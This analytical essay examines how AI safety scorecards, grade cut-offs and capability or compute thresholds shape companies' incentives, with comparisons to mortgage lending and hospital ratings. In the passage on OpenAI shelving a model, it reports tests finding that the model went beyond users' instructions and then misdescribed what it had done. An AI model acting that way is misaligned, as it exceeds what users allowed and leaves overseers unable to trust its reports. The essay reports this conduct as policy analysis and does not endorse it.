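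Amazon scored 0% for justifying the risks it leaves out, because its framework omits manipulation and loss of control without explanation. That item carries 5% of the total weight, so a limited explanation that earned 25% would add 1.25 points. That is about 1.5 times as much as a promise to stop building a dangerous model would add, and it requires much less commitment.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI says a company could score 51% by copying the best practice on every item, and calls this the "peer ceiling". The paper's abstract gives 54%, which fits the definition better. The 51% is based on a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, one of four equally weighted groups of items, but 28% is only OpenAI's score for that group. Combining the best score on each item in the group gives about 39%, which raises the overall ceiling to 54%.

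Companies could gain the most points by copying practices in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because industries such as banking have long used risk officers, board committees and internal audits, which a company can copy. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for measuring the risk from an AI model or deciding how much is acceptable.

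The ceiling doesn't show that one company could do all of this at once. On 24 of the 65 items, the best score came from a company other than the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Those five may have something to learn from the companies that scored best on these items. But a company with less capable models may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to keep them.

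A company could also score above the present ceiling. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so the first to make that promise would earn points that the ceiling doesn't include. Making the promise requires no new science, unlike earning many of the missing points in risk analysis.

### Letter grades instead of percentages

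SaferAI previously graded companies out of 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, also propose broad grades, from A to F, on seven criteria:

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.
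- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it.
- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can confirm this.

Graders use 21 indicators, such as safety margins and incentives for staff to comply, as guidance but don't normally grade them separately. Each letter grade reflects how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the effort matches the stakes. For a C, the framework must satisfy the core of the criterion with effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes". A D means it satisfies the criterion only partially and needs major improvements.

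A company that wrote one sentence on each topic would score badly under this rubric, because the grader judges credibility by looking for a convincing account of how the company's measures would keep risks down and for evidence that they would work. The rubric also treats redundancy as a strength, which gives a company with good internal checks a reason to add outside ones. SaferAI's higher-result rule largely removes that reason for Amazon.

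A company that gets a D for robustness may not know what to do next. Alaga and colleagues admit that their grades might not lead to usable recommendations, whereas SaferAI wrote suggestions for all 780 of its scores. Alaga and colleagues also expect graders to have trouble telling the middle grades apart.

They advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for every other criterion would not deserve praise, but if an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0, it would average 3.6, between a B and a C. For anyone who still wants a total, they suggest multiplying the results for the three groups of criteria. Suppose these results run from 0 to 1. A framework with 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for the other two groups averages 0.63, while one with 0.5 for all three averages 0.5. With multiplication, the first gets 0.08 and the second gets 0.125,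 so the second ranks higher.

The formula also puts a weight in front of each result, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every framework's total by the same number. A scorer who wanted effectiveness to count for more could square it. Multiplication also removes some of the benefit of partial credit, since a company with a zero in one group gains nothing from improving in another.

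### Small errors and half-measures

The main argument for partial credit is that a weak company can always raise its score with a small improvement, unlike the company with a budget of 7 under rule (d) in the earlier example. On SaferAI's scale, even Cohere can gain a few tenths of a point by writing one better paragraph, and it can use the suggestions to see what to include.

Partial credit also limits the damage from grading errors, which are probably common. When researchers scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, they initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Ambiguous wording and differences in how much detail companies published were among the main sources of disagreement.

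Suppose a quarter of SaferAI's scores are wrong by 25 points, at random in either direction, and all items have equal weight. The typical error in a company's total is then √(65 × 0.25 × 25²) / 65, or about 1.6 points. An error that size could easily reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), but it would not erase Anthropic's lead over Cohere. Errors cancel out less if a grader is consistently lenient. At SaferAI, one researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed the scores for consistency between companies. Any remaining leniency would probably raise all twelve companies' scores in the same group of items, which would distort the percentages more than the ranking.

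The most serious objection to partial credit is that half a safeguard may protect nothing. SaferAI scores companies on whether they precisely define their protections against misuse for every level of capability. G42 did so for its first three levels but not for the fourth and highest, and got 50%. Anthropic also got 50%, with detailed measures for a lower level and only general aims for the next one up. Both companies earned half the points for the easier part of the work, without precisely defining protections for the models most likely to do serious harm. One reasonable defence of these scores is that the protections a company has described are useful for its present models. But readers can't tell from the percentage that the most important protections are the ones missing.

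Graders also have the most discretion at the middle levels, where each step is worth the most. On the item about stopping work, xAI got 50% for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Amazon got 25% for a firmer but narrower promise not to deploy. A grader who cared more about firmness than scope could defend the opposite order. The paper's scores for this item are also inconsistent. The main text gives OpenAI and Meta 50% each, while the appendix gives OpenAI 25% and Meta 75%.

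## Cut-offs and grade boundaries

Small differences between graders matter most when a company's score lies close to a boundary. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index and received a C+. In the Summer 2026 edition it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and received a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much between the two editions, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

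### From averages to letters

All seventeen overall grades in these two editions are consistent with rounding each average down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it was only 0.04 below a B- and 0.36 above the minimum for a C+. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have received a higher grade in 2026. Anthropic would have had a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D- instead of an F.

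| Company | Score | Grade | Points short of the next grade | Points above the bottom of its grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | 0.47 |
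| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 | 0.33 |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If the six domains count equally, that equals 0.12 points in one domain, or 0.84 points from one reviewer if all seven graded that domain. A B is worth 1.0 more than a C, so a single reviewer who gave OpenAI a B instead of a C for governance could have raised its score to about 2.30 and restored its C+. This assumes the published score is exact. If the unrounded score was 2.275, the same change would have fallen just short. In the winter, OpenAI had kept its C+ by an even smaller margin. If one of the eight reviewers had marked it half a letter lower in one domain, it would have had a C then too.

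Two of the eight winter reviewers also left before the summer edition, one new reviewer joined, and the number of items rose from 35 to 37. Replacing one winter reviewer with someone who graded OpenAI a quarter of a letter lower throughout would account for the whole drop, so OpenAI may have done nothing worse in those months. FLI ranked it first in risk assessment in the summer edition, ahead of Anthropic, though both companies got a C+ in that domain.

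### What a cut-off does to effort

A company facing a cut-off is like Holmstrom's salesperson with a monthly target. It is likely to work hardest when it is just below the cut-off, and it has little reason to try when it is far below or already above.

Suppose that reaching the next grade is worth B to a company, and that raising its score by d points costs kd², so that each improvement is harder than the last. A company g points short will make the effort if kg² is less than B, or equivalently if g is less than √(B/k). If B is 4 and k is 100, the limit is 0.2 points. A company 0.19 points short makes the improvement because it costs 3.61, but one 0.25 points short does nothing because the cost would be 6.25. A company that has already reached the grade gains nothing from a higher score, and may let its score fall towards the boundary if its present practices cost money to maintain.

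On these assumptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the strongest reasons to work for a higher grade after July 2026, and Meta and Mistral had the weakest. But this prediction is too precise for the Index, because a company doesn't know how seven people will read its documents and so can't aim for exactly 2.30. Google DeepMind was 0.01 above a C- and Meta 0.02 above a D, so both also had a reason to keep improving to avoid a lower grade. Companies can aim much more precisely when they can work out the result in advance, as with a waiting-time target or a limit on computing power.

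The size of the reward also matters, and OpenAI may gain very little from a C+. The best evidence on cut-offs comes from lending and health care, where researchers can compare thousands of cases on either side of one.

### Lending at a credit score of 620

American lenders judge borrowers partly by their FICO score, which uses a person's credit history to rank how likely they are to miss a payment, or do worse, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with scores below 620. A borrower with 619 is almost exactly as risky as one with 620, so if their loans turn out very differently, the likely cause is how people in the mortgage market use the cut-off. Economists call a comparison of cases just above and just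 below a cut-off a regression discontinuity.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, concentrating on those for which borrowers had provided little documentation. It found more than twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The borrowers just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average of 5%.

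Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to firms that pool them and sell shares of the pool to investors. Investors could see a borrower's credit score but not whether the lender had asked how secure the borrower's job was. On this theory, investors were readier to buy loans to borrowers who scored above 620, so lenders expected to sell those loans and took less care over them. Among borrowers who had fully documented their finances, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, but defaults did not change significantly there. Lenders had less left to find out about these borrowers, so carelessness did less damage.

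Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders were less careful above 620 but reject this explanation. The data that Keys and colleagues mainly used included only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether a loan at 620 was more likely to be sold than one at 619. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also covered loans that lenders had kept. They followed the loans for three years and counted payments 61 days late as defaults. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%. The share of loans sold hardly changed, and if anything fell by 0.6 points. The pattern was similar at 660.

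They trace both numbers to a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Lenders' software for assessing applications then used the same cut-offs.

Such a rule can be quite sensible. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, a borrower repays with probability x, and an investigation costs c per dollar lent and detects a share s of the people who would default. The investigation saves the lender (1 − x)s per dollar on average, so it is worth doing only if (1 − x)s is greater than c, which means x is less than 1 − c/s. Suppose an investigation costs one cent per dollar and catches half the would-be defaulters. The lender then investigates everyone whose chance of repaying is below 98% and turns away the would-be defaulters it catches. As a result, the default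 rate among accepted borrowers doubles at the cut-off, from about 1% just below it to 2% just above, even though the lender has made no mistake.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, also examined loans that banks had kept. They again found that securitisation affected lenders' decisions on poorly documented subprime loans, partly through how long it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) maintained that the cut-offs cannot be used to measure any such effect. The disagreement matters a great deal for explaining the financial crisis but less here, because on both accounts lenders examined borrowers above the cut-off less carefully and those borrowers defaulted more often.

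The lenders using the score changed their behaviour, while the borrowers being scored seem to have done little. Keys and colleagues note that deliberately raising a FICO score usually takes three to six months, and the difference in defaults returned faster than that after two states repealed laws that had interrupted it. AI scorecards could affect customers in a similar way. A purchasing department might ask a supplier with a C for its security records but accept one with a C+ without asking, so it would know least about companies that had only just passed.

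### Hospital targets and penalties

Between 2001 and 2005, the British government rated every National Health Service trust in England from zero to three stars. Trusts run hospitals and ambulance services. Their ratings depended heavily on a few targets, many of them for waiting times, and a chief executive could lose their job over a zero. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe both large improvements and plenty of gaming. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in spring 2004.

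Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Their records showed a spike in arrivals just before the eight-minute mark and far fewer just after it. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Arriving after 7:50 instead of 8:10 makes little medical difference, but it could change the service's rating. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result, according to one estimate from inside the hospital.

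A target can do more good than harm even when results spike at its cut-off. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that departures from emergency departments bunched just before the four-hour target and that doctors admitted more patients to hospital to meet it. But the target also shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. The researchers attribute the lower death rate mainly to faster treatment. Waiting time was closely connected to what patients needed, so even efforts made to meet the target saved lives.

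Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, scores hospitals on harms such as infections acquired during a stay, and pays the worst-scoring quarter 1% less for a year. More than 700 hospitals paid the penalty in its first year. Sankaran and colleagues (2019) compared hospitals just on either side of that year's cut-off and found no significant difference in their later rates of hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths.

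This is evidence that receiving the penalty did little to improve a hospital. It doesn't show whether the threat of a penalty works, because hospitals on both sides of the cut-off faced the same threat the following year. The programme also penalises a fixed share of hospitals, however well they all do. A hospital can improve and still lose money because others improved more, and it doesn't know beforehand what score it needs. That makes it harder for hospitals to do just enough to avoid the penalty, but also harder for a weak hospital to plan a way out of the bottom quarter. A scorecard that gave failing grades to the worst three AI companies every year would have the same properties.

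### When crossing a threshold is expensive

A company benefits when its model is below a capability threshold, because the safeguards required above it may be expensive and may delay the model's release. The company therefore has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold, and it usually designs, runs and interprets the tests itself.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its responsible scaling policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the most direct account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if a model crossed the next thresholds for weapons or for automated AI research and the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky describes an "enormous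 amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the company's safeguards adequate. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky has an interest in showing that the policy he replaced was harmful, and he gives no example of a test result that the pressure changed. But he is describing an incentive inside his own company, and companies seldom admit to such incentives. His account also matches what the simple model predicts about distance from a cut-off.

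Anthropic's third set of safeguards, ASL-3, was difficult but achievable. Among other things, it required the company to make its models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) from users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, many departments cooperated because of the target, on work that would otherwise have competed with their own priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the products, keep their running costs low, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy.

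People generally understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against attacks by states, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without something close to a pause. He says the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. The company could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that it wouldn't need to meet the standard soon. He concludes that targets work best when they are "ambitious but achievable".

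Even the achievable target may have led Anthropic to prioritize the wrong work. For security, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected more ordinary security work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated insiders. If it did, the target was unrealistic, and if it didn't, Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without the data limits.

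#### Acting before the answer is known

The main evidence that companies do not simply avoid thresholds is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to the model without having determined whether it needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had shown that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic therefore could not avoid the requirement by testing too little, as it could have if the policy had required safeguards only on proof of danger.

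Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new policy, reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Even when a policy's threshold looks exact, there can be a wide range of results for which the company has to decide for itself whether a model has crossed it.

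Anthropic chose the stricter answer in 2025, but the filters needed only moderate extra computing power, and the company describes the overall costs as reasonable. The episode shows that a company will choose the stricter answer voluntarily when the added costs are fairly low. It gives little evidence of what a company would do at a threshold that could stop its main business. The precautionary label may also have benefited Anthropic. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the company had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment because it had never declared that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

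OpenAI suffered a more visible loss in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

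The word "quite" suggests a narrow miss, which is when a company has the strongest reason to find a favourable interpretation. OpenAI either did not try this or did not succeed. But this was a standard for releasing a model, and failing it did not require OpenAI to declare that the model had a dangerous new ability. Outsiders also see only the failure that became public. To know whether the standard usually holds, they would need to know how many earlier models passed it narrowly and whether anyone adjusted the tests first.

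#### Moving the line

Unlike hospitals or borrowers, companies write their own thresholds and can also change them. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that the new policy has one threshold for AI research, at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This is roughly the old policy's second, higher threshold, and Anthropic no longer commits to making the same case. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

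A threshold can also be too high to matter, or have no clear consequence. In the Winter 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute praised Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes but thought Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. It credited xAI with numerical thresholds but complained that the company hadn't said what it would do if a model crossed them. Companies have no reason to misreport results measured against thresholds like these, but the thresholds also don't protect anyone.

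### Thresholds for computing power

Lawmakers have tried to avoid the ambiguity of capability tests by counting computation instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

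A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so it can aim for a total just below a threshold much more precisely than it can aim for a particular grade. Suppose one company plans a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations and another plans 5 × 10²⁵. The first can avoid the European presumption, which applies above 10²⁵, by cutting about 5% of its training, which would probably make little difference to the model. The second would have to cut 80%, and leading companies have more to lose by training a weaker model than by complying. Any bunching just below the threshold should therefore appear among smaller developers whose models are near it anyway.

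There is no well-documented case of a company holding a training run below either figure to escape the law. Perhaps few do it, but bunching would also be hard to see. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 1.1 × 10²⁵. Developers can also get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer before it responds, which does not count towards its training total. This may make commercial sense whatever the law requires, so even a run that stopped just below the line wouldn't show why the company stopped there.

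The European cut-off allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does. This discretion reduces the reward for staying slightly under the cut-off, but it also makes the duties less predictable for companies that aren't trying to evade them.

### Softening a cut-off

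The easiest remedy is to publish the numerical score beside the letter grade, as FLI already does. Readers of the Index can see that the scores behind OpenAI's C and C+ were 0.03 apart. But journalists tend to report letters and ranks, so the number helps mainly those who open the report.

FLI could also show how uncertain each score is by publishing the spread of reviewers' grades, while keeping individual grades confidential. Suppose the seven reviewers' overall scores for OpenAI had a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average would be 0.5/√7, or about 0.19, and a range of two standard errors either way would run from 1.90 to 2.66, which covers a C-, a C and a C+. Comparisons between companies would be somewhat more certain than this range suggests, since a harsh reviewer is probably harsh to everyone. Even so, if the report gave OpenAI's grade as "C- to C+", it would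 be difficult to present a drop from C+ to C as news.

Smaller steps reduce the distortion. The calculation below estimates how much a real improvement of 0.01 raises a company's chance of a better result, assuming its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Rule | Company's position | Gain in the chance of a better result |
|---|---|---|
| One pass mark at 2.3 | OpenAI, at 2.28 | 3.9 percentage points |
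| One pass mark at 2.3 | Google DeepMind, at 2.01 | 0.07 points |
| One pass mark at 2.3 | Meta, at 1.32 | Practically zero |
| A boundary every 0.3 points | Exactly at a boundary | 4.1 points |
| A boundary every 0.3 points | Halfway between boundaries | 2.6 points |

With a single pass mark, almost all the incentive goes to OpenAI. With a boundary every 0.3 points, close to FLI's spacing, a company in the worst position still has more than 60% of the incentive of one in the best position, if every step up is worth the same. Using many letter grades therefore distorts effort much less than you might expect from OpenAI losing its plus. The distortion would be greater if customers cared about only one boundary, for example if they refused to buy from any company with an F.

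Smaller steps can help with capability thresholds too. If crossing each threshold adds only a modest duty, a company loses little by admitting that it has crossed one, as Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 suggests. But as with partial credit, an incomplete safeguard may give no protection, so a law or policy that requires protection against a determined state attacker will include a large step somewhere.

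Karnofsky prefers to separate the measurement from the penalty. Under the new policy, Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the level of risk, and finding a high risk no longer triggers a pause. He expects this to make the reports more honest. The change also removes the strongest consequence of an alarming report, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Having outsiders measure the risk would address the same conflict of interest without removing the consequence, but they would need enough access to test the model properly and income that didn't depend on the result.

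## All-or-nothing items and minimum requirements

A cut-off can apply to a single item as well as to a total. Suppose a scorecard has ten items worth ten points each, and a company meets nine of them but has no protection against theft of its model. If that protection is an all-or-nothing item, the company scores 90 and can accept the gap. If it is a minimum requirement, the company fails no matter how many points the other nine items are worth.

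In the notation of the basic model, all-or-nothing items give a score of S = Σ wᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if the company meets item i and 0 if it doesn't. A minimum requirement multiplies the sum by one of the g's, so a company that fails that item scores zero overall. Many real rules are milder, and missing the minimum may limit an organisation to the second-best grade or lower its grade by one.

### A hundred yes-or-no items

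The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 all-or-nothing items worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives every item a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four items concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release.

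To earn the point for one item, a company must name the five largest public datasets, by volume, that it used to build its model. A company that used forty datasets gains nothing by naming a sixth. The limit makes the item simple to meet and check, but the dataset that matters most for safety, perhaps a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, could easily be too small to make the list.

Another item gives a point to companies that disclose their security measures against theft or unauthorised release of the model's weights. Two companies with very different security can both earn this point, because the Index rewards disclosure, not protection. Once a company has earned the point, the item gives it no reason to add detail. On SaferAI's scale, by contrast, a fuller account of security can keep raising the score until it reaches 100%.

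The example of a satisfactory disclosure shows companies what to publish and how much is enough. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported carbon emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes from training its model. Wan and colleagues count this as a disclosure, although the upper figure is 150 times the lower one. With yes-or-no scoring, the company had little reason to narrow the range. It published no figure in 2025. The Index's team raised the standard for several items that year to make the disclosures more useful.

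Any point can also make up for any other. Five items concern the assessment of risks, including which risks the company considered, and another five concern the measures that reduce them, including the one on model theft. A company that missed all ten but met every other item, such as publishing how much water it used to train its model, would score 90. No company except IBM has scored that high.

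The 2025 results are roughly what one would expect if companies collected the easy points and left the rest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. Anthropic also earned every point that OpenAI earned, except those for a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws and for a policy on keeping and deleting data. This overlap could arise because both companies started with the easiest items or because they run similar businesses, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

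### Contesting a point

In 2023, the Index's team scored ten companies from public information and let them rebut the scores before publishing the final results. Since 2024, it has asked companies to submit their own reports, and that year it discussed disclosures with many of them for several months. A company can therefore learn that it narrowly missed an item and add what is missing.

Letting companies contest their scores is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but companies have a reason to correct only some of them. Suppose the scorers get ten items wrong for each company, wrongly denying five points and wrongly awarding five. The errors cancel out, so each total is accurate. A company that successfully contests only the five denied points ends up with five points too many, while one that doesn't take part keeps its accurate total. For comparison, Anthropic's score fell by five points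 between 2024 and 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them more extensively scored considerably higher. They attribute this to the companies' effort. That probably explains most of the gap, since a company becomes more transparent by answering questions, but one-sided corrections could account for part of it. The scorers could reduce this problem by rechecking a random sample of the points they awarded whenever a company contests the points they refused.

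Partial credit has the same bias, but each dispute affects the score less. A company that is just short of meeting a yes-or-no item gains the whole point if it wins the dispute. On SaferAI's scale, it would usually gain one level, worth between 10% and 25% of the item.

### When another route might be as safe

A yes-or-no item has to specify what counts as a yes, and the scorer may choose a safety measure that a careful company doesn't need. Readers raised this problem soon after Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch. Some of its deployment items gave a company credit for keeping the weights of its most powerful models private, or for naming a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing them. But other deployment items required specific safeguards that only a company with private weights could use.

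One reader pointed out that a company might have an excellent process for assessing risk, conclude that its current model was harmless, and release the weights for good reasons. The company would lose points for lacking safeguards it didn't need. He thought the items should apply only once models were powerful enough, provided the company had a credible plan for that moment. He suspected that any scorecard built from a list of specific measures would have this problem. Another critic noticed that the site's governance items gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, which older and larger companies may rely on.

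Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and hard to fix. His example was an item that required companies to verify their customers' identities. He thought that, strictly speaking, it should also accept a company that had shown it was ready to start verifying them and had named a reasonably low level of risk at which it would. He had not written the items that way because he didn't think it would change any company's score at the time, and because covering every nuance makes a scorecard harder to read.

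His alternative wording also has a weakness, which came up in the same discussion. If a company can earn the point by saying it is ready, it may never have to do the work. If an item accepts either a safeguard or a plan for one, companies will mostly offer plans, because plans take less work. The objection is strongest for security, where a company can't easily prove that it could protect a model it has not yet had to protect.

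One solution is to score the result instead of the method. For example, a company could earn credit if well-funded professional testers failed to break into its systems, however it kept them out. This requirement is harder to satisfy with a document, but somebody has to pay for the test and judge whether the testers were good enough. For many severe risks, no such test exists yet.

### A safety limit on hospital ratings

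The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates hospitals from one to five stars. According to its presentation for hospitals, *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), CMS sorts 52 measures into five groups (mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care) and averages the measures in each group. It then takes a weighted average of the groups and divides hospitals with similar amounts of data into five clusters, one for each number of stars. To get a rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety of care.

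Because the total is a weighted average, good results elsewhere can make up for poor safety. Safety counts for 22% of the total when a hospital has data in every group. A hospital one standard deviation below average on safety and one above on everything else gets 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. A hospital half a standard deviation above average on everything gets a lower total, 0.50.

A few hospitals got five stars despite safety scores in the lowest quarter. CMS therefore added a final step to the calculation, in two stages. In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars. From 2027, any such hospital loses one star, unless it has only one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

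| Stars before the safety rule | Stars in 2026 | Stars from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 rule is a minimum requirement for the fifth star, because no result on the other measures can make up for missing it. Under the 2027 rule, which is a penalty, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can still get four stars, but only if the rest of its record would earn five.

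These rules affect very different numbers of hospitals. The 2026 limit took a star from 15 of 3,203 rated hospitals. *CMS Updates Pay, Price Rules And Adds New Quality Steps For 2026* (Walker, 2026) reports the agency's estimates from 2024 data, which showed that the limit would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the one-star penalty 459, or about 16%. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) gives the penalty's wider reach as a reason for the second stage, since the agency wanted a higher standard of safety from hospitals at every level, not only the few at the top.

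In 2026 the limit doesn't affect a three-star hospital with poor safety unless its other results reach five stars. From 2027 the same hospital can gain a whole star by leaving the lowest quarter for safety. A one-star hospital gains nothing from either rule until it improves enough to earn a second star, so the new rule gives no direct incentive to the hospitals with the worst overall records.

Patients may not notice the 2026 limit because CMS doesn't mark the affected hospitals on its public website. A hospital that lost its fifth star over safety looks like any other four-star hospital there. The hospital can find out whether the limit cost it a star by comparing its total with the published range for five stars.

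### What the hospitals objected to

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) opposed both stages. It argued that a problem affecting 0.5% of hospitals didn't justify a major change, especially one that would mostly affect hospitals with two or three stars. It said those hospitals' ratings already reflected their safety if the existing method worked properly. It also argued that changing how ratings are calculated doesn't make any hospital safer.

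The first argument is reasonable against the one-star penalty, which affects far more hospitals than the handful that prompted the change. It is weaker against the four-star limit, which affects almost no hospitals beyond that handful. The second argument is correct about the calculation, but it leaves out the possibility that hospitals will respond. CMS has not shown that they will, and earlier evidence from its penalty for hospital-acquired conditions is discouraging.

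The AHA also objected that hospitals' safety scores aren't comparable. CMS has eight safety measures, six of them for infections, and scores a hospital only on those for which the hospital treats enough patients. One hospital's result may rest on bloodstream infections and another's on complications of knee surgery, so a patient who needs a colon operation learns little from comparing them. The AHA added that large hospitals face more risk of losing a star simply because they have enough patients to be scored on more measures.

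This is true compared with hospitals that have fewer than three safety measures, which are exempt. Among the rest, hospitals with fewer measures may be more likely to land in the lowest quarter by chance, because an average of three measures is less stable than an average of eight. Suppose each measure has an independent random error of one standard deviation, and the lowest quarter begins 0.4 standard deviations below the average. A hospital of exactly average quality would land in the lowest quarter 24% of the time with three measures and 13% of the time with eight.

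America's Essential Hospitals (2025), which represents hospitals that treat many poor patients, agreed that a hospital with poor safety can currently get too high a rating, but called the new rules "blunt quartile-based penalties". Its members' patients are often sicker, and some have no stable housing, which can raise infection rates even when staff follow every protocol. It also pointed out that a hospital could move in and out of the lowest quarter only because other hospitals improved or declined, and asked CMS to consider a fixed standard instead. The AAMC (2025), which represents teaching hospitals, wanted CMS to balance safety against mortality and patients' experience.

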